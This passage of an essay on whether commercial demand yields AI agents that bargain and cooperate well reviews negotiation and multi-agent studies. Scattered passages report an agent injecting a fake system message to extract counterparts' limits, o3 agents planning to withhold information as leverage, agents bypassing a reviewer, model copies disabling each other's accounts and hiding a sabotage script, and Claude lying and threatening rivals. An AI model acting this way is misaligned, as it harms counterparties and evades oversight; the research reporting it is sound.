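Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the payoffs in their contract and format examples to illustrate the problem, but they also analyse recorded bargaining between 13 real models. If two people each chose the model that served them best, one would pick Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both people to Gemini models, excluding one outdated version, raised their combined payoff by about 11%. If that version was allowed, the restricted game had another equilibrium, in which the combined payoff was lower than with no restriction. A scheme of recommendations and discount vouchers raised the combined payoff by about 30%, or roughly 20% after subtracting the vouchers. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages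 matter less than the finding that the wrong restriction could do harm. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets correct themselves and that intervention can backfire, and they want research on how to tell when mediation is needed.

### Repeat business, reputation and platforms

So far, the vendor has gained nothing from treating counterparties well. But a buyer who squeezes a supplier today may need that supplier next year. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who showed in 1984 that self-interested players can sustain cooperation if they expect to meet often enough. In the invented example, where a deal is worth $20 to the customer, taking an extra $3 stops being worthwhile if it makes more than 15% of counterparties refuse one later deal. Repeat business thus moves part of the counterparties' benefit into B(own).

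This is a good reason to expect decent behaviour towards regular suppliers. It is much weaker when two strangers trade a used bicycle, and it doesn't apply to a pedestrian who was never a customer. It is also weaker when a large buyer's suppliers can't afford to leave.

Reputation could extend the effect to strangers, if they can find out whose agent they are dealing with and how it has behaved. Shahidi and colleagues expect markets to need verified identities for this, because one person can otherwise run many agents under different names. Agents would also have to behave consistently. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) argues that developers have practical reasons to build more lasting dispositions into models, for instance because businesses want agents that work as persistent "employees". If that happens, past behaviour will become a better guide to future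 behaviour. But an agent can build a reputation for driving hard bargains, and customers might prefer such an agent.

Large platforms are a better objection, because they can earn money from both sides. Suppose a platform supplies every agent in the invented example and takes 30% of everyone's gains. It would earn $6 million from closing more deals and nothing from moving prices, so it would drop the price skill, which is an improvement. But preventing breakdowns would earn it only $1.5 million, because 90% of the damage falls on people who don't use the platform.

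*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when AI providers advise many people who then meet each other. In a single round, a provider can change the outcome only if it advises people on more than one side of the same interaction. In one example, two people each lose 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that person loses 5 and the other loses nothing. A provider with 90% of the users tells them all to cooperate, since they mostly meet each other. A rival with the other 10% tells its users to defect. The large provider's users lose 2.3 on average, and the rival's lose 0.4.

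The model keeps market shares fixed, but real users could switch to the provider that exploits the others. Competition might therefore remove a large provider's incentive to cooperate. But when people mainly need to make the same choice, large providers have good reason to promote common formats. In a game that rewards whoever is in the majority, the larger provider's users do better.

Shaki and colleagues prove that cooperation can hold even between rival providers if the rounds repeat and the providers are patient enough. This is true even though users never learn which provider advised the other side. But the same theorem allows nearly any outcome in which each provider gets more than it could secure alone, including quite bad ones, so it does not show that companies will end up cooperating.

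A platform can also profit from keeping agents apart. Rothschild argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place* that platforms can restrict how agents communicate, which makes it harder for users to leave and lets the platform keep more of the gains. Amazon's block on Muse may be an early case. Market power also has mixed effects on research. Arrow showed that a monopolist can gain less from an invention than an inventor who sells to a competitive industry, because the invention partly replaces profit the monopolist was already making. He allowed one counterargument, that a monopolist may capture more of an invention's value.

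### Predictions by skill

The objections change the forecast most for dealings between regular partners or between people on the same platform, and hardly at all for harm to third parties. Teams of agents with a single principal are the easiest case, because an agent that helps a teammate also helps the customer who pays for both. The reasoning would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if the evidence in the right-hand column were found.

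| Skill | What the economics predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Vendors improve both deal-closing and price-claiming, with more effort on price. Agents for large firms improve faster than agents for consumers. | Vendors improve joint gains even where customers can't see them, or customers mostly choose agents by how well both sides do. |
| Teamwork | Agents that serve one principal learn to work well together. Cooperation across vendors comes later. | Commercial teams keep failing at simple handovers after customers have noticed and complained. |
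| Commitment | Methods appear first on platforms that can enforce them. Methods that work between independent agents lag behind. | Rival vendors adopt an open method early, without a platform, large customer or government pushing them. |
| Avoiding conflict | Vendors fix frequent breakdowns that cost their customers money. They spend little on rare ones that mostly hurt others. | Vendors pay to find and prevent rare, costly conflicts before an accident or legal duty gives them a reason. |
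| Regard for third parties | Vendors do little unless liability, insurance terms or rules make someone in the deal pay for the harm. | Customers choose agents that spare outsiders, even when these agents cost more or win worse deals. |

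## Does demand for negotiating assistants produce better bargainers?

Language models have become good at bargaining. In simple simulations, the stronger ones close almost every deal that would benefit both sides. But the companies that sell negotiating agents may have had little to do with this improvement, and they can charge extra for a better bargainer only if customers can recognise one.

### Better prices that people barely noticed

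The market where the folding bike was sold tested whether a stronger model gets better deals and whether its principal can tell. Anthropic recruited 69 employees and gave each a $100 budget, paid afterwards as a gift card and adjusted for what their agent had earned or spent. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then traded on Slack without checking back with their principals.

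Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only the deals from one all-Opus run were carried out, and participants learned which run it was after they had answered a survey. In that run, the agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to swap the goods, and one received the same snowboard he already owned.

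In the mixed runs, people with Opus, the stronger model, closed 2.07 more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. Participants in the real run averaged 5.4 deals each, so at those rates the price advantage would be worth about $14 a person. Anthropic notes that this may overstate the effect if Opus agents were also better at spotting good opportunities.

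Participants hardly noticed any of this. They rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Participants also ranked the four runs after seeing what their agents had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would turn up about a third of the time. But 28 people are too few to show that there was no preference, since the true share who would prefer Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%.

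Real customers would have even less evidence to judge by, because they would see one result instead of four. This makes it hard to sell a better bargainer to consumers at a higher price. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for an agent like this, but they may have been thinking mainly of the convenience of not having to sell their old things themselves.

Customers may also ask for the wrong thing. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard sold their items for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sellers' prices, and they didn't help buyers either. A consumer who chooses an agent for its advertised toughness might therefore gain nothing from it.

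### Was there more value, or did it just change hands?

Every extra dollar that an Opus seller earned came from a buyer, so the price differences are claimed value. Both sides presumably gain from each extra deal, but the agents were competing for the same goods, so an Opus user's extra purchase may have been one that a Haiku user would otherwise have made. The real run, in which every agent was Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199. One of those three was also all-Opus, so the comparison doesn't fully separate stronger agents from weaker ones, but it gives no sign that stronger agents increased the amount of trade.

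Liang and Xu invented the business in which their agents bargained, so they could calculate the largest possible joint profit and directly measure how much of that value the agents created. A shop orders goods that cost the supplier $30 each to make and sells them for $60 each. Only the shop's agent knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and they have ten rounds to agree.

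The study tested a strong, a middling and a weak model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in 9,840 negotiations. In the main trials, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible profit. The strong models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) achieved 98.9% of the possible profit and the weak ones 91.0%. The weak models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which the strong models never did. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, so there is probably little value left to create in a negotiation this simple.

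The division of the profit followed a different pattern. The buyer's share averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was as good as its rivals at creating value, but it kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to another company's model. A supplier that picked it for its ability to find efficient contracts would have given most of the profit to its customers. A company choosing such software therefore has good reason to ask about its own share and much less reason to ask about the total, as the economics predicts.

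A customer can also change its share with one line of instructions. Both agents' instructions stated how much value each side would lose with every round of delay. These stated levels of patience explained 90% of the variation in how the agents split the profit, far more than the choice of model did. A company is free to tell its agent to act more patiently than the company really is.

The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would need 1.25. If each round of delay destroyed between 10% and 60% of a party's profit, as the instructions stated, the agents lost about a third of the possible total to delay. But a round between two agents takes seconds, so the real loss would usually be tiny.

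### Why pleasant agents did well

An agent can benefit its own principal by being pleasant to the other side. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from the instructions. GPT-4o-mini is a small OpenAI model from 2024 that newer ones have overtaken.

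The agents completed 180,098 negotiations. Some were over the price of a piece of furniture, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Others were over a rental contract or a job offer with several open terms, where an agent could create value by conceding a term that mattered less to its side in return for one that mattered more. The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed, the value it helped create, the impression it left on its counterpart and how quickly it finished.

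They also had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents earned more for themselves and created more value, but only because they reached agreement more often. Among contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones and created no more value. Dominant agents got better terms when they made a deal, but their negotiations broke down more often.

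MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. One, The Art of the Deal, had instructions to use ruthless tactics and not to care about fairness. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to put rapport above everything else, and then to use what it had learned to get as much value as possible out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming and creating value, and leaving a good impression.

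This supports the idea that the market can supply cooperation. When talks broke down, an agent earned nothing in the furniture negotiations and only 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the others. A company that sells such agents therefore has a selfish reason to make them pleasant, especially if it charges for each closed deal.

There are two reasons for caution. Warmth was not assigned at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, also reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however coldly the other treats it. A small supplier that depends on Walmart could easily be in this position.

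A trick also made one agent in the competition, Inject+Voss, one of the best at claiming value. It sent its counterparts a message that looked like an instruction from the system they were running on. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and assured them that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. The agent's overall ranking suffered because its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12%. A commercial agent wouldn't necessarily be penalized this way, since its customers don't normally see how the other side felt about the deal.

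The same commercial motive should lead companies to fund a defence, because an agent that reveals its customer's negotiating limits loses that customer money. Pactum's technology chief entered the competition, and Pactum's *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* describes the competition as a reminder that negotiating agents need strong safeguards.

The overall winner, NegoMate, won because its instructions told it to prepare before speaking by working out its aims, how much each term mattered and when it should walk away. An agent that prepared in this way, and kept its notes hidden, earned the most points in the contract negotiations. It was also in the top 1% for creating value and left the second-best impression. In early 2025, a person had to think of writing such instructions. The six stronger models that Liang and Xu tested a year or so later all had reasoning built in,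 so some of what won the competition is now a standard feature of general models.

### Mistakes that customers see and mistakes they don't

A good bargainer also has to know when to refuse a deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as buyers and sellers of 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, so in some negotiations the only right outcome was no deal.

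The weakest model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For OpenAI's old GPT-3.5, the rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 stayed below 3% on both measures. Newer models have since superseded all five. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent in the study that had $500 to spend on an iPhone and agreed to pay $900.

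The market fixes this kind of fault quickly, because a customer who has spent $400 too much will complain. The company doesn't need a better bargainer to prevent the overspending. Ordinary software can block any payment above the limit, as Walmart's spending caps do.

Other losses in the same study were harder to see. Buyers with weak agents paid up to 2% more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's, and sellers with weak agents earned about 9.5% less. Agents with large budgets tended to accept any price they could afford, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of agents with tight budgets. A spending cap doesn't prevent this, and a customer who sees a purchase within budget has no reason to complain.

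Something similar happens when an agent has to choose among several sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for up to 100 customers deal with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with live music. Their agent searches for suitable businesses, asks questions, receives offers and pays for one. The best choice is the cheapest offer that meets every requirement.

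When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got close to the best possible result for customers. But the agents were poor at comparing offers. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some conditions. This does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but a business can gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

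Increasing the number of businesses the search returned from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Current agents may well do better, because all of these models now have successors and the researchers ran GPT-5 with as little reasoning as possible.

If this weakness persists, though, customers won't discover it, because they can't see offers their agent never asked for. The companies would have to run tests like this one themselves, which costs them less now that Microsoft has made the simulated market freely available.

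### When every trader holds out for a better price

If all the agents in a market get better at claiming gains for themselves, the total gain can shrink. Most stock exchanges use a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers post prices and a trade happens as soon as a buyer's price meets a seller's. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed in the laboratory that ordinary people trading this way soon find the price that produces the largest total gain, even though none of them knows what it is. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated his experiment with language models.

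Each of their markets had 11 buyers, each with a private maximum price, and 11 sellers, each with a private minimum. These limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The ideal result is six trades at about $2.00, which together create $7.50 of value. The researchers ran ten markets with each of three models, and each market lasted five rounds. These are the averages for the last round, beside Smith's human traders:

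| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | $0.07 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | $0.23 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | $0.56 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | $0.31 | 67% |

None of the models matched the humans, and the smallest and cheapest model came closest. GPT-5.4 did worst in most rounds. Its agents improved their offers one cent at a time and often failed to reach a price anyone would accept. In the fourth round they achieved 36% of the possible gain, or $2.70 out of $7.50.

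The comparison with humans is rough because it relies on one human session, and the models took turns in random order, with a limit of 300 turns a round. People soon get bored of haggling by the cent, but an agent loses nothing by continuing until the round ends. All three models now have successors, but they date from 2026 and belong to much the same generation as those that did so well in Liang and Xu's negotiations. So skill at bargaining with one counterparty doesn't guarantee a good result in a market full of similar agents.

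Customers might correct part of this problem. An agent that holds out and never trades earns its customer nothing, and the customer will notice. If one company sold an agent that settled sooner, its customers would probably make more money than its competitors' customers. Commercial pressure may therefore work better here than in the case of the unseen restaurant, where the customer gets dinner either way.

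### A limit that no bargainer can beat

Even perfect bargainers miss some of the possible gains from trade. Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own number. If they traded whenever the value was higher than the cost, their combined gain would average 1/6. But the buyer can push the price down by understating its value, and the seller can push it up by overstating its cost. When both do this, they sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited them both.

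Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no set of rules can fully solve this problem, as long as both sides are free to walk away and nobody subsidises the deal. In this example, the best possible rules produce a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. If *x* is the value minus the cost, the average gain is then

∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x*, from *x* = 1/4 to *x* = 1, which is 9/64.

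That is about 84% of the possible 1/6. The other 16% is lost however skilled the agents are.

Liang and Xu's agents could score above this limit because their shop and supplier always had something to gain from trading, and both knew it. The loss also shrinks quickly when many buyers and sellers meet, as in a double auction. The limit matters most when two strangers bargain over a single item that may not be worth trading, such as a used bicycle.

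Once agents come close to the limit, a better bargainer can only change the price. To create more value, the two sides would need a safe way to reveal what the item is worth to them. Telling the truth is risky. The agent that bought the folding bike announced its $100 budget at the start and still got a reasonable price, but Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers' agents revealed a high budget and then paid more than the listed price because the seller's agent raised its demand to match. A company that wanted to reduce the lost 16% would therefore have to work on proof and trust rather than haggling.

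### Who or what improved the agents?

Commercial work on negotiation could have produced the skill that these studies measured, but there is better evidence that it came from general improvement in the models. The clearest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that differed mainly in size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger ones got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. Models in one family usually share most of their training, so the larger ones probably had no extra training in bargaining. Project Deal also fits this explanation, since its results depended on the choice of model rather than on instructions to bargain hard.

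General improvement is not steady, however. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models at Visa. Each model ran a simulated shop that competed with three simple pricing programs for 24 customers, and had to work out the customers' tastes from its wins and losses. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most, $2,976, but this was less than a third of what a shop with perfect hindsight would have made. The newer Opus 4.7 earned $1,492 at the same settings.

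Thompson sampling, a statistical method from 1933, earned $1,426 in the same market, beating nine of the 21 combinations of model and settings that the researchers tried. GPT-5.4 also earned far more when it reasoned more, making $266 with no reasoning and $1,936 with a lot. Setting prices isn't quite the same as negotiating, but a company that just installed the latest model could have lost half its profit.

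Targeted work can therefore still improve how models bargain. The MIT competition showed how much instructions alone can improve a weak model. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The purpose-built agents claimed the most value, though the others often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models did about equally well. According to *LLM Rationalis?*, four language models held to extreme positions regardless of their leverage, whereas people adjusted to theirs. A developer could presumably train a model to do better.

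Some researchers have gone further and built agents specifically to negotiate. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that such agents outperformed trained MBA students on PieArena, a test based on exercises from a business school's negotiation courses. This shows that deliberate design can produce very good negotiators. But as in most of the other examples, researchers did this work, not a company responding to customers who wanted a better negotiating product.

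OpenAI gave the MIT competition free access to its model, and Microsoft, Visa and Anthropic paid for their own studies. All four companies would benefit from more trade between agents, so they probably supported this research partly in the hope of future sales. But most of the research measured how well existing models bargain and didn't try to improve them.

The companies that sell negotiating agents may well have improved them a great deal. Vertice, for one, expects its contract data to help. But Pactum's advertised results, such as the number of negotiations and the discounts won, can't show how much is due to its own work and how much to the underlying model.

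A large customer could test this by dividing its suppliers at random into two groups, then using the vendor's agent to negotiate with one group and a general model to negotiate with the other. Both should have the same limits and instructions. The customer would have to record the suppliers' gains as well as its own savings, or an agent that was merely tougher would look better. It should repeat the test when the next generation of models arrives. If the vendor's agent kept its lead, the cause would be product development, but if the lead disappeared, that would suggest customers had paid for a skill that new models would soon have provided anyway.

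## Does demand for teams of agents produce agents that work well together?

Teams of agents with a single principal are the easiest case for the market, because the customer who pays for the agents gets all the gains from their cooperation. A vendor that captures 30% of its customers' benefit therefore gets 30% of the gains from better teamwork, twice its share of the gains from closing more deals in the invented example. Better teamwork also doesn't require a rival vendor to adopt the same standard. If the market can't supply good teamwork here, it probably can't supply it between agents with different principals.

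### How a team works and what the customer sees

Coding agents are the clearest example. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding tool in which a lead agent delegates to several teammates, which research, debug and build in parallel while coordinating with each other. In such teams, each agent often works on its own copy of the program, so its unfinished changes don't break the others' work. When it finishes, it opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge its changes into the shared version. If two agents have rewritten the same lines, someone has to resolve the conflict. Tests then check whether the combined program works.

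A customer mostly sees whether the program works, how long it took and what it cost. Most coding benchmarks test one agent at a time, so they don't measure even these things for teams, as *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) points out. The paper proposes testing whether a team can start from a list of requirements, divide the work, deliver a complete system and improve it after feedback, while also measuring the time and computing the team uses. A team whose agents cooperate poorly could still do well on all of these measures if the vendor gave them jobs that hardly overlapped.

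### Teams that checked enormous proofs

The most impressive teams of agents in 2026 *formalised* known mathematical proofs, which means they rewrote them in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In September Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. The only mathematical help from humans was one researcher's occasional instructions about what to prioritise.

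But several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements each theorem depends on. Agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on, so they didn't need to ask each other what they were doing. Each proof had its own file, so many agents could work without editing the same text. Plain-language descriptions helped them find results others had already proved.

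Researchers at Columbia University built Prove2Me, which the university's DAPLab (2026) describes as a place for humans and AI agents to work on proofs in parallel. Its lead designer now works at Anthropic. So a university group supplied what this team lacked, but it built the platform for mathematics rather than as research on cooperation in general.

Two months later Anthropic managed without it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents produced the proof again in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and their proof was a seventh as long. One agent led the other 999. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in an ordinary database, and a grader checked each proof they submitted. No researcher steered them during the run, although software reminded the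 lead agent 19 times how much time was left.

The team had substantial human help before it started. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 lemmas from the September proof. The comparison suggests that a stronger model needs less special machinery to work in a team. However, the stronger model was presumably also better at mathematics, and it had a head start, so the experiment can't show how much the teamwork improved.

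Axiom Math's agents needed much more direction. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is about 15,000 pages long. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), people first divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Lead agents then broke down the hard arguments, and an agent that needed an unproved result could hand it to another agent.

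The agents wrote code faster than Lean could recheck it, so Axiom's engineers had to build a new caching system. When the agents found a serious gap in a published argument, two of the mathematicians behind the original classification helped work out a different argument, which the agents then proved. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors.

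These projects show that large teams of agents can do valuable work, but mathematics in Lean is unusually well suited to them. The statement of a theorem specifies exactly what one agent must deliver to another. Agents also don't have to trust a teammate's claim to have proved something, because Lean checks the proof, whereas most office work has no such checker.

### Pairs that did worse than one agent

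*CooperBench* shows what can happen when agents have to rely on what they tell each other without being able to check it. It contains 652 programming tasks based on real open-source projects. In each task, two agents must each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible but often require changes to the same code. The agents can message each other freely, but they can't see each other's work. They succeed if their changes merge and both features pass their tests.

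Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that had to add both features. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but pairs that could talk did no better than pairs that couldn't. Talking did help them avoid editing the same lines. These conflicts occurred 29.4% of the time when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and 51.5% of the time otherwise. Even agents that had agreed on who would edit which lines could still fail to agree on what the code should do.

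The researchers read 50 failed attempts and identified what went wrong in each. In 42% of them, an agent clearly explained what it was doing and its partner ignored the explanation. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the code was missing after the merge. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as unanswered questions.

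The researchers suspect that training partly explains the most common failure. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify, since users may try to mislead them, but an agent in a separate workspace has to believe what its partner reports. Rewriting the agents' instructions helped only a little.

A vendor might reasonably ignore this result, because a customer will use one agent for a job that one agent can do. Teams are worth using on jobs that are too large for one agent or would take it too long. Still, SAP, which sells such teams, supported the study alongside public funders such as the US National Science Foundation, so at least one vendor saw a reason to help measure the problem.

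### Teammates that held back for no reason

Agents with the same owner can also fail to cooperate because they act like rivals. In Yadav and colleagues' simulated workplace, o3 agents achieved 94.9% of the best possible result when software answered their requests, but only 16.9% when they had to rely on each other.

The researchers also examined what the agents wrote privately before each action. They classified 39.3% of o3's notes as deliberate non-cooperation, such as plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with 0.0% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it had nothing to bargain for. The notes fit the agents' behaviour, though a model's written reasoning may not be what drives its choices.

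A short instruction telling agents to ask for what they need, send what others ask for and immediately submit finished work raised o3's output by 83%. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information shared, when a finished task was worth $10,000, nearly tripled it. Even then, the o3 team reached only about half of the best possible result.

A customer who tried both models would have chosen Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 79% with no special instructions, and would have got a better team without understanding any of this. Across eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with the teams' output (0.16), so it was a poor guide to this choice. It is therefore risky to assume that the next model will work better in a team, and vendors have a good reason to test teams before selling them.

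### Do newer models do better?

All the models in those two studies date from 2025. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested newer models in teams of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

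Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in this test, both merged its work and shared files extensively. It made little difference whether Anthropic assigned roles or appointed one agent as chief executive, and the games were all bad.

A customer who looked only at the number of merged pull requests would have been satisfied with Opus 4.8. Keeping agents apart is often a sensible way to run a team, and it may be all that many customers need. But it means a vendor can sell a productive team without improving its agents' ability to cooperate.

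Working together brought mixed benefits in a search for security flaws in 15 software projects. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the team's discoveries were in places the separate agents had not been told to search, and in the areas both searched, the two approaches used about as many tokens per flaw. The team was useful mainly because its agents could decide where to search. They also built tools and specialised as they went.

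Another test required agents to share what they knew. Groups of four had to make a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer, while facts that only one of them knew pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

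Teamwork therefore seems to be improving quickly, at least among one company's models. But Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". Its own results on the hiring task somewhat contradict this, since stronger models did better, though unevenly. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests how agents plan physical tasks together, also found that models good at one kind of coordination weren't necessarily good at others. Success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Letting agents talk helped, but less than pooling all their information in one place.

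Some of the improvement probably comes from training that companies do for their products. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that AI companies now train agents to work under a lead agent. He expects more of this training because companies want agents to take on larger tasks. Developers have little reason to publish how much this training helps, so its effect is hard to separate from general improvement.

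### From teammates to strangers

An agent that deals with a stranger's agent shares no lead agent with it, and probably can't check what it is doing in a shared database. Few experiments test whether agents that are good at teamwork still work well together under these conditions. *The Collaboration Gap* predicts that future systems will combine agents from different developers, with different information, tools and permissions, and it notes a lack of studies on how such agents collaborate without a fixed protocol. Several of the bargaining experiments mixed models from different companies, but Yadav and colleagues gave all ten agents the same model. A direct test would have agents from different developers work on one project on behalf of different principals.

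A stranger's agent may work differently, have different goals, or both. The most encouraging results are for unfamiliar partners that share a goal. Programs that learn a game by playing with copies of themselves can develop conventions that nobody else understands. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents wrote programs to play Yokai, a cooperative card game that depends on memory. The researchers varied the agents' instructions and paired programs that the agents had written separately. These pairs beat earlier methods in all three versions of the game, and in one version the best of them also beat the human score used for comparison.

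Perhaps strong models succeed here because they tend to have the same ideas. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Thinking alike helps when two agents have to guess the same convention, but it hurts when they need to do different things. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that shared a job queue all flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Agents from different developers may think less alike, which would make it harder for them to guess the same convention but easier to do different things.

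Working together well is harder for agents when their goals differ. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents had separate tasks in a shared workspace, with no common reward and no instruction to help each other. A reviewer was supposed to check changes to anything that belonged to another team. The agents cooperated despite their different tasks, but they did so through favours that bypassed the reviewer, which risked harming the teams the reviewer was there to protect.

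Those tasks were separate, though, and didn't directly conflict. Anthropic also asked three copies of the same model to translate one program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. Opus 4.8, which had merged its work smoothly in the game-building teams, gave one of these scripts a harmless-looking name so that the others wouldn't find it.

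Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some an agent had first locked the others out. This is a large improvement, but the agents were copies of one model, and may understand each other more easily than different models would.

Training for teamwork could even make an agent worse at dealing with strangers. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes its training for work under a lead agent helped make its agents defer to other agents, including those that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Deference that is useful in a team is dangerous when the other agent works for someone else. Training agents to resist others can also cause problems. After Anthropic trained Claude to do business tasks and to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened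 rivals and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

Ideally, an agent would trust the partners that deserve it. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, without warning the agent that any scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing a route fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed at about 85%. So newer models may learn to distinguish reliable partners from unreliable ones without becoming more suspicious of all of them.

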